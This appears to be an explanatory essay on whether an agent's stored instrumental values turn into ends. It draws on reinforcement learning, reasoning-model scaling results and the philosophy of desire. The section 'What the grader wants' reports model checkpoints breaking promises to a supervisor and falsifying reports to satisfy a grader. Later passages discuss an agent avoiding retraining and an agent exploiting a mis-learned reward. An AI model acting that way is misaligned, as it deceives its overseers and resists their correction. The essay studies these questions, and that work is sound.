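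With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. The same network without search had a rating of 3,055. A player rated 200 points higher has a 75% chance of winning, so with a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never beat the version that searched. AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that also used search, beat the European champion in 2015 and had a rating of 3,144. Within two years, the policy stored in AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong without any search.

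Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards of different sizes, then varied how many positions they searched before each move. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the computation during play. For example, a program that needed to search 450 positions to reach some level would need about 30 with ten times the training, and about 2 with a hundred times.

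The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than training. He suggests that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all of them. The exchange rate favours stored policies when a program will play many games, because the program is trained only once. But that rate compares programs of equal strength, and developers usually want the strongest program they can afford. More search still made well-trained programs stronger until they approached perfect play, so a developer with more computation might increase both training and search.

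### How much language models gain from reasoning

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared early reasoning models with models that answered directly. On three tests of science and mathematics, the improvement was equivalent to that from roughly ten times as much initial training. This figure includes the benefit of the reasoning models' extra training, so it does not measure the value of longer answers alone.

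Extra reasoning usually helps less as an answer gets longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models on 60 competition mathematics problems. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-32B, solved 28.2% with 500 tokens of reasoning, 37.8% with 2,000, 46.5% with 4,000 and 50.2% with 6,000. The last 2,000 tokens added less than half as much as the 2,000 before them.

Reasoning also helps models less with recalling facts than with solving problems, since it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models on factual questions and found that reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. It helped in 18 pairs, apparently by letting the models retrieve knowledge they already had. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) similarly found that a larger reasoning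 budget improved Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by less than 2%.

How these gains change as models improve depends on the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a weak model mostly repeats its failures however long it works, a moderately skilled one can find correct solutions with more work, and a very skilled one already solves most questions with little extra work. The gain from reasoning should therefore rise and then fall as a model gets better at a given task.

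There is evidence for both halves of this pattern. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) trained models with written reasoning and then had them answer without it. On harder competition problems, models with 4 billion parameters did up to 30–37% worse than with full reasoning. The gap narrowed as models got larger, and at 32 billion parameters it was 1–2% on two easier sets of problems. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested how well models perform simple operations on the letters of words. Reasoning made almost no difference to one model on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and made another worse at recognising palindromes.

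On harder tasks, newer models often gain more from extra computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much success increased with each tenfold increase in tokens, once a model had begun to solve tasks at all. It then calculated the rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between this increase and the models' release dates. The correlation was 0.94 for cybersecurity challenges and 0.60 for both FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. It was only 0.20 for a test of software engineering, 0.07 for Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 for a test of medical questions.

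Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure an answer without reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that models often reason even when told to give only the final answer. They therefore also forced direct answers by writing the beginning of the answer for the model and stopping it at most 16 tokens later. On competition mathematics, reasoning raised the score of Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of their 36 models, by 2.7 points compared with telling it to give only the answer, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing a direct answer. When told to give only the answer, it had still answered at length on 79% of the questions.

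The choice of comparison also changed the relationship between skill and gain. Among 29 open models, each extra point of accuracy on forced answers went with about 1.07 extra points of gain from reasoning on the same kind of mathematics. The figure was only 0.03 for answers that Ariel and colleagues had requested but not forced. Forced answers are a better measure of what a network can do without reasoning, and by that measure the stronger models benefited more from reasoning. Models were also more likely to answer at length when a question was harder, which fits a learned tendency to think when thinking helps.

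According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models from three leading developers reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off. So the most capable language models now do more explicit reasoning than their predecessors, at least on difficult tasks, even though their immediate answers have also improved.

But these tests measure reasoning about how to reach a goal that someone else has set. A model can write 10,000 words about a mathematics problem without having to consider whether the problem is worth solving. More reasoning lets an agent re-derive means from ends, but the agent can also use all of it to work out how to reach a goal it hasn't questioned, like the driver who plans a detour to the old house.

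### Noticing a change

An agent that plans further ahead notices some changes sooner. In the corridor, an agent that looked only one step ahead still walked to the key even though it knew the chest was empty, while one that looked two steps ahead had no reason to.

More reliable stored values can instead lead an agent to rely on them more. Suppose an agent checks its stored choice on one trip in 20, chosen at random. If the choice becomes stale, the agent takes 20 trips on average to find out. If the choice becomes so reliable that checking it on one trip in 200 is enough, finding out takes 200 trips on average. The agent may be right to check less often, since changes are rarer, but each change does more damage before the agent discovers it. A better model of the world can compensate if it lets the agent recognise indirect signs of a change, such as a broken lock on the chest, and plan when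 it sees them.

Few experiments measure whether more capable language models notice stale values sooner. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that changed what models believed about the source of their reward.

### What the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) examined how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work.

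They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

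gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate of the style when users want it.

The gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour if the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, and zero if both used it 70% of the time out of habit. The researchers contrasted the grader with someone else because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

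The fuller paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports the results for four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. Training changed the models' preferences much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

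Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
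|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

One interpretation is that the model was coming to rely less on stored proxies for reward and more on fresh reasoning about it. As in the tests where rats learned to dislike the food they had worked for, the model had no chance to learn from new rewards before it was tested. The late checkpoint still adjusted its behavior sharply, which a model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises would not have done. Højmark and colleagues draw a related contrast between a model that has learned a narrow trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, and one that thinks about what the grader will reward.

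That interpretation goes further than the results. The experiment did not measure whether the model's stored proxies weakened, and the model could have kept them while becoming more sensitive to the grader. Doing whatever the grader wants could itself be a stored tendency that training strengthened because it worked on so many tasks. The model would then work out what the grader wanted each time, without reconsidering whether to care about it. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose.

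The late checkpoint also did not clearly reason more about graders than the early one. In a separate set of tests, both wrote out such reasoning in about 30–32% of their transcripts. This is only weak evidence against the interpretation, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

One training run also provides only limited evidence about capability. Later checkpoints were more capable, but they also had more practice at earning reward, and either could explain the change. Højmark and colleagues considered several explanations, including that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none of them could account for the results. They accept that other training runs might differ, and vigji looked for a similar trend in Olmo 3 but did not find one.

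The promise test also shows that a model can know what its developers want without acting on it. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests, then made the promise and broke it. More knowledge would not have corrected this behaviour, because the model already knew leadership's view.

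### Clean and messy goals

Whether an agent wants to correct a stale value may depend on how its goals relate to the rest of its thinking. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith contrasts clean and messy goal-directedness. In the clean case, an agent's goals are separate from its general ability to pursue goals, so changing the goal would redirect everything it can do. A messy agent behaves as if it had goals, but because of a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations set off. It may be hard to say which of these are ends, which are means and which are just skills.

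A clean agent could start from its goal and work out whether each means was still useful. A messy agent might have no such goal to start from. It could notice that saving money no longer gets it anything it wants, yet still be strongly inclined to save and unable to tell from its own thinking whether it ever valued saving only as a means.

Carlsmith places people between agents that reason explicitly about means and ends and agents that act on local habits. People can work out how to do a task they have never seen, but someone who walks past a jar of cookies may grab one without having decided to. He expects AI systems that must adapt to many environments to need explicit reasoning, but pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of environments favours habits. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, although the same instincts might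 fail with cryptocurrencies. Since every mind has limited resources and experience, he thinks even somewhat superhuman AIs will probably still rely partly on such habits.

His example of two workers on a factory farm shows why better reasoning might not remove it. Bob cares about animals and takes the job to earn money for animal charities. Fred loves doing the work efficiently. Even if they are equally intelligent, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. Bob's plan to act against his feelings is sound, but it does not get rid of them. A stored value could likewise persist in an agent that knew the value was out of date.

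### Values that become more systematic

Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent could make messy values cleaner by learning to represent them as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone with many separate moral intuitions might become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about increasing welfare. An agent doing this has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

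This process can turn ends into means. Someone might value honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, and decide that honesty matters only because it usually increases welfare. They might then lie whenever lying seemed useful. This change is the opposite of the miser's, and it suggests that more reflection could make an agent less attached to some of its values.

Even so, a more systematic agent would keep using stored values. Ngo considered whether simpler values would require too much calculation, since a utilitarian would have to work out from first principles which actions were good. He concluded that an agent could "cache" its instrumental goals and pursue them by default, so it would not have to repeat the calculation for every action. Such an agent could still act on outdated values, but it would have a reason to correct them when it noticed.

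Further training could also narrow an agent's values. Ngo imagines an AI that values acquiring resources and then trains entirely in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if valuing money were simpler, the broader value might disappear. The AI would then be less able to recognize that money had stopped being useful, because it would no longer value resources in general.

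One commenter objected that an ideal agent with several ultimate values would have no reason to replace them with a simpler one. It might use the simpler value to save computation, but it would always remember that this value was a shortcut and keep checking it against the originals. The commenter thought people fail to do this because their values drift. The more often they think in terms of a broad value that began as a shortcut, the more they come to care about it for its own sake.

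Ngo agrees that drift probably explains part of what happens in people, but he thinks the main reason is that the original values are often too vague to check against. For example, someone with rules against killing may have no settled answer when the rules conflict, and a simpler value gives them one. He also expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people because they will have less need to simplify, and he accepts that the whole account is speculative.

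Ngo suggests that an AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world instead. If values can merge in this way, noticing that a means has stopped being useful might correct only part of the problem. The AI could abandon a useless stockpile at once, since it would now value the stockpile only as a means to power. It would have no similar reason to give up power, even if it had originally valued tools and resources only because they helped it do its tasks.

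## Whether a stored instrumental value is a terminal value

By one common definition, every stored value is a terminal value. The entry *Terminal vs instrumental* calls a preference terminal if it is "derived locally rather than by looking at further or distant consequences". The agent in the corridor heads for the key by looking up the number 10, without considering what the key leads to, so it derives its preference for the key locally.

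Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, which shares much of that entry's text, also describes an event's instrumental value as depending on what happens after it. It warns that adding up instrumental values may count the same value more than once. In the corridor, the start is worth 9, the key is worth 10 and the chest gives a reward of 10. The total is 29, but the agent earns only 10 points. On this description, the stored 9 and 10 are instrumental values, even if the agent never thinks about the chest.

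The definitions conflict because one is about how the agent arrives at its preference and the other is about what the stored number measures. We can't tell from either definition whether the miser treats money as an end, so looking at how an agent behaves helps.

### Five tests

Any of these could be a sign that an agent pursues something as an end:

1. It keeps pursuing the thing after learning that it no longer leads to anything else.
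2. It keeps pursuing the thing through long experience without any further reward.
3. If someone blocks the usual way of getting the thing, it makes a new plan.
4. It stays with the thing, or accumulates more than it could use.
5. It resists attempts to make it stop.

Suppose four agents still go for the key after someone has emptied the chest. The first has a habit of walking that way. The second has a stale TD value of 10 for the key. The third chooses getting the key as its goal out of habit, then plans a route. The fourth receives 2 points for every step it begins at the key, because its designer put some of the key's value into the reward.

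| Test | Habit of walking | Stale TD value | Habitually chosen goal | Reward at the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores news that the chest is empty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persists through many empty chests | Yes, if repetition alone maintains it | No | No | Yes |
| Makes new plans | No | Only if a planner uses the value | Yes | Yes, if it can plan |
| Stays at the key | No | No | No | Yes |
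| Resists correction | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |

The news doesn't stop any of the four, although it would stop the shopper who heard about the earthquake. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) calls this kind of insensitivity a hallmark of habitual action. If ignoring the news were enough to make something an end, a rat that kept pressing a lever for food it disliked would value pressing for its own sake, which seems wrong.

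Repeated trips to the empty chest distinguish the agents better. The stale value and the habitually chosen goal both fade, but the agent that gets a reward at the key keeps going to it. This test can also mislead, because an agent whose training has been switched off will keep pursuing its goal whether or not that goal is a terminal value.

The test of new plans is close to the most widely held philosophical theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A cruder version counts any disposition to act as a desire, which implies that people who stutter want to stutter.

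But people also make new plans for things they want purely as means. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people have too little time to keep reconsidering everything, so they settle on intentions and reason about how to carry them out. Someone who intends to catch the 8.15 train will look for a taxi if the bus is late, but doesn't want to be on the train for its own sake. A habitually chosen goal may be closer to an intention like this than to an end. One difference is that the person catching the train can usually remember the purpose of the trip, while someone pursuing a goal out of habit may have forgotten what it was for.

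The test that best fits the miser is whether an agent stays with a thing once it has it. An agent moves on from a state that is merely valuable, but may stay in one that gives enough reward. But an agent that chose the key as its goal every morning could end up with a roomful of keys without ever having wanted that many. Many ends also fail this test, such as climbing a mountain for its own sake, because the climber comes back down.

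A TD learner takes several trips to give up the key, which can look like resistance, but it does nothing to prevent the change. To resist in a stronger sense, an agent has to foresee the correction and plan around it. Suppose a technician will retrain the agent tomorrow to ignore keys. A planner that judges futures by how many keys it gets would expect fewer keys after the retraining, so it would have a reason to avoid the technician. Steven Byrnes, who writes about how a brain-like AI might be motivated, expects an AI with preferences about outcomes to want control over anything that could change those preferences, other things being equal. But an agent that wanted keys only to open full chests would have a similar reason to avoid the technician. Its resistance would show that it had some end, but that end need not be keys.

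The tests disagree most about habits, which may last for years without producing a new plan, and habitually chosen goals, which may produce a new plan every day but fade after a week of empty chests. People will call the habit an end if they care most about persistence, or the goal if they care most about flexible pursuit. Only the agent with a reward at the key can pass all five tests, and it never pursued the key as a means.

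### Habits without values

A habit may not involve a stored value. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe an old view, which several psychologists still hold, that habits form through repetition whether or not the action brought a reward.

A simple rule of this kind gives each action a strength between 0 and 1. The strength moves halfway to 1 whenever the agent takes the action, and halfway to 0 whenever it does something else. Starting from 0, three trips to the key raise the strength of that habit to 0.875. If someone then empties the chest, two more trips still raise it to about 0.97. The same two trips would lower a TD value of 10 to 2.5. The habit weakens only if something else, such as planning, leads the agent to take a different action.

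In a 2019 study, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig used a computer simulation instead of animals to explore the idea that habits come from repetition rather than stored values. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains that if habits were mainly stored values, learning the new value of an outcome should be enough to change them, but if they come from repetition, people would need to practise doing something else. A simulation can show that repetition is enough to produce habits, but not that people's habits form this way.

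Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, give a similar account of what triggers a habit. People gradually learn to associate a response with a place or with whatever they did just before, and that place or action then triggers the response "without a mediating goal". This fits the example of the driver who takes the old turning.

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, extend the doubt from habits to choice in general. They argue that the brain may often learn what to do without working out what each option is worth on a common scale. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor trained by a critic might end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Nobody could work out the actions' values from those weights, because the last two actions are equally good but have different weights, and the fourth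 has the same weight as the worst action.

Hayden and Niv also cite an experiment in which people learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. People then chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one. They tended to choose the better losing option, perhaps because they had learned to pick it over its partner. This is hard to explain if people had stored what each option was worth. They might still have stored how good each option was compared with its partner, which is a more limited kind of value. Hayden and Niv also argue mainly against the economist's notion of what a single item is worth, not against the expected sum of future rewards that a TD learner stores.

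If a habit stores no value, it has no value to classify as instrumental or terminal. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems odd to say that he wants the radios on, let alone that he wants this for its own sake. Some misers could save money in the same way, out of long practice. Such a habit wouldn't explain a miser who counted his money with delight or thought up new ways to save.

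### Storing a reward instead of a value

An agent could also store the reward itself by learning to predict it and then rewarding itself when nobody else does. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) compared an agent that did this with an ordinary learner.

Each agent moved around a grid of 5 by 5 squares with three obstacles and a green square. It lost 0.045 points for every step forward. For the first 6,000 episodes, a simulated caregiver gave the agent 0.4 points whenever it reached the green square. The caregiver then left, and only the penalty for stepping forward remained.

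The ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square. Without the caregiver, it got the most reward by not moving forward, and further training taught it to do that. It was trained with PPO, so it probably had a critic's stored values as well as a policy, but neither kept it going to the green square for long.

The other agent had a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. Its total reward was

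U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped the agent learn. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five obstacles. Agents that kept learning from the internal reward did better than agents whose training had stopped (p < 0.05), and not detectably worse than agents that still had a caregiver. The internal reward made the green square much more like an end than a stored value did, by the test of long experience.

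But this depended on how well the network had learned the caregiver's reward. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly rewarded. The stored reward persisted, but it no longer matched what the caregiver wanted.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked the second player's path, and only the agent could move it. The agent with an internal reward kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, since the agent has nothing more to do. The agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal, unless it could work out why the caregiver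 approved.

They didn't test this, but it would both reward a means by mistake and make the mistake last. The agent might then move boulders that weren't in anyone's way. They also suggest that people might store rewards like this because nobody can plan far enough ahead to discover everything that helps them survive. It can therefore be efficient to value for its own sake what earlier generations learned to pursue. The resulting goals may no longer match the original rewards very well.

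The study shows what an internal reward could do in an agent that researchers built to have one. It doesn't show that people have such a mechanism or that an ordinary agent would develop one. But it suggests that how long an agent keeps pursuing a former means depends heavily on whether the agent stores it as a value or as a reward.

### Desire as reward or as expected reward

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder draw the line between ends and means in much the same place. In their reward theory of desire, people desire something for its own sake if their brain treats it as a reward when they get it. "Reward" here means whatever drives reinforcement learning. The man who turns on radios doesn't desire them to be on, because he is only disposed to turn them on. Pober (2024) sets out this theory in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* before criticizing it.

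According to the theory, the agent in the corridor doesn't desire the key for its own sake, because reaching it gives no reward. This holds even though the key has a stored value of 10. If the designer gives the agent 2 points for each step it spends at the key, then the agent does desire the key for its own sake.

Pober thinks the reward theory gives the wrong answer about some people. He imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult, Homer buys one, unwraps it with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. The theory implies that he hadn't desired a Milky Way since childhood. Its defenders can reply that he desired a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar, and proposes that we desire what the brain's reward system expects to be rewarding.

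His main argument is that desires must be active before people have what they want, because desires cause people to try to get it. The brain responds to a reward only once it arrives, but it can respond to an expected reward in advance. This is a good argument that expectations drive action, but it is less clear whether they are also ends, since people can act on an expectation about a means.

Arpaly and Schroeder object that desires, unlike expectations, cannot be true or false. The objection applies well to stored values, because the key's value of 10 becomes wrong when someone empties the chest, but an end cannot become outdated in that way. Pober replies that desires already involve representations of the world, so he sees no reason they cannot also involve predictions about it.

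Even on Pober's theory, the key would not automatically become an end. When monkeys learn that a light predicts juice, he takes their response to the light as a sign that they desire juice. Similarly, the agent's response to the key would be a sign that it desired whatever was in the chest. But Pober requires an actual link in the brain between the cue and what it predicts. A TD learner that stores a single number for the key has no such link, so it is hard to say what, if anything, it would desire.

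The choice of theory also affects how we judge people. Arpaly and Schroeder think that addiction makes the brain expect too much reward from a drug without changing what the person desires, and that this can make the person less responsible for taking it. If expectations are desires, as Pober believes, that argument fails. Both theories share a weakness noted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that if desire is a kind of learning, a creature could want sunny days without ever feeling or doing anything about the weather. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the argument for the original theory relies on "reward" meaning the same thing in learning theory as in ordinary life.

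Other philosophers rule out learned ends. John Pollock held that people desire only pleasure for its own sake, and that this desire is innate. He thought people also become conditioned to like features of situations, which saves them from calculating what those features lead to. On his view, someone could like a feature strongly and for a long time without valuing it as an end.

Sotala (2016) takes nearly the opposite position in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which people have received rewards, so that people come to value those situations "for their own sake". The brain may store part of this value as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. For example, someone who avoids zoos because they fear snakes may become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest going to one. The feeling spreads back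 to earlier and earlier situations, much as value spreads from the key to the start.

Sotala distinguishes value from reward, but he doesn't explain why storing an expectation of reward should make someone value a thing for its own sake. His evidence also suggests that the brain stores more than a single number, because rats that normally dislike very salty food want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that state. His definition of value leaves out things that people want without liking, such as compulsions, because he thinks liked things matter more, though he calls this preliminary. By this definition, a miser has a value if he enjoys his money, but may have only a compulsion if he saves without enjoyment.

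Byrnes once wrote that when the brain judges a thought to be good, the calculation looks the same whether the thought is good as a means or as an end. He deleted that part of his series in January 2026, saying that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. The claim would not have settled whether a stored instrumental value is a terminal value, because a person can often say why they want something even if the brain scores all good thoughts alike.

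An example from Byrnes's series helps explain why stored values persist after a person learns new information. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He knows that it would cause intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him almost indifferent. He infers that the brain changes its valuations a great deal after direct experience and only slightly after hearing or reading about something. If so, a person could fully believe that a means was useless and still feel drawn to it.

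### Means that other means depend on

Richard Ngo doubts that the distinction between means and ends describes people well, and compares values to genes. The genes for chlorophyll matter so much to plants that they rarely change, and other genes evolve in ways that keep them working. They are hard to replace because they came early and so much now depends on them. Someone could make good predictions by calling them evolution's "terminal" genes, even though evolution has no such ends.

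Ngo thinks people develop in a similar way. They begin with some early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become fixed and give rise to further strategies. He would describe which of a person's goals have power over which others, and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

On this account, people can keep pursuing a means without having stored a high value for it. Suppose someone saving for a house moves to a cheap flat, becomes an accountant and makes thrifty friends. If they stop wanting the house, they may keep saving because so much of their life is now built around saving. In a TD learner, by contrast, the start's value depends on the key's, but this dependence doesn't keep the key's value from falling.

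Daniel Kokotajlo prefers to compare goals to an organisation, in which the founders are terminal goals and the employees are instrumental ones. The founders hire people to help them, those people hire others, and the founders can usually fire anyone who stops being useful. But some employees are "sticky", or hard to fire, and the staff can end up with power over the founders. Founders can also be demoted, as when someone whose job rewards lying decides that honesty was only ever a means. Kokotajlo asks whether the founders should press a button that has no downside and ensures that the organisation eventually uses its resources for their original aims. If they should, then turning means into ends is a common failure, and a more rational agent would do it less.

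Others who replied to Ngo gave counterexamples. Many people do a job for years and never come to love it, though it is clearly a repeated means. People also come to love some things after trying them once, for no particular purpose. Both are everyday observations, not experiments, but a theory in which means regularly become ends has to explain why so many don't.

Another critic argued that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is real because only instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach for their health may stop if they learn that it isn't healthy, but someone who eats it for the taste would have no such reason to stop. This test works for people who think about why they eat spinach. If someone eats it out of habit, the new belief may make no difference, and eating spinach would wrongly count as an end. A better test would be whether they would stop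 after thinking it over with enough at stake.

Ngo also holds that a mind cannot create a new goal without making it terminal to some extent, just as a company cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. One critic replied that we can work out what to do directly from a goal in small cases, and asked why larger plans should be different. A natural answer is that agents have limited computation. This explains why an agent would store something, but it could store intentions, advice or values with reasons attached, and none of these has to become an end.

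### What a means leaves intact

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that a means differs from an end in what the agent tries not to damage. Suppose someone cares only about baking a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, they don't care if the oven melts. If they go out for cocoa powder first, they must not break the eggs or the oven in their hurry, because they still need both. The goal of getting cocoa comes with unstated limits that the goal of baking the cake lacks.

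In a restaurant, these limits extend to other people. A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the restaurant doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef has reason to spare ingredients and tools in general, and to put the eggs back where others will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish, so a chef who saw the cake as a means would try to keep them available to everyone, while one who saw it as an end might take them all.

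Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI whose goals are all of this kind, with no terminal goal at the top. They hope it would be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it and would keep out of their way. This is a research proposal, and they have not yet worked out exactly what such goals would look like. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the chef, who is considerate of the other chefs because they share an aim, might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city.

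Their argument suggests another way to tell whether a means has become an end, by checking whether the agent still protects the things that made the means useful. The answer depends partly on how the agent stores the value. Suppose getting the cocoa home is worth 9 if the eggs are intact and 0 if they are broken. A TD learner that stores both values will take care of the eggs, even if it doesn't know they are for a cake. An agent that stores only the goal "get cocoa", with an average worth of 9, may plan the fastest route through the kitchen and knock the eggs off the counter.
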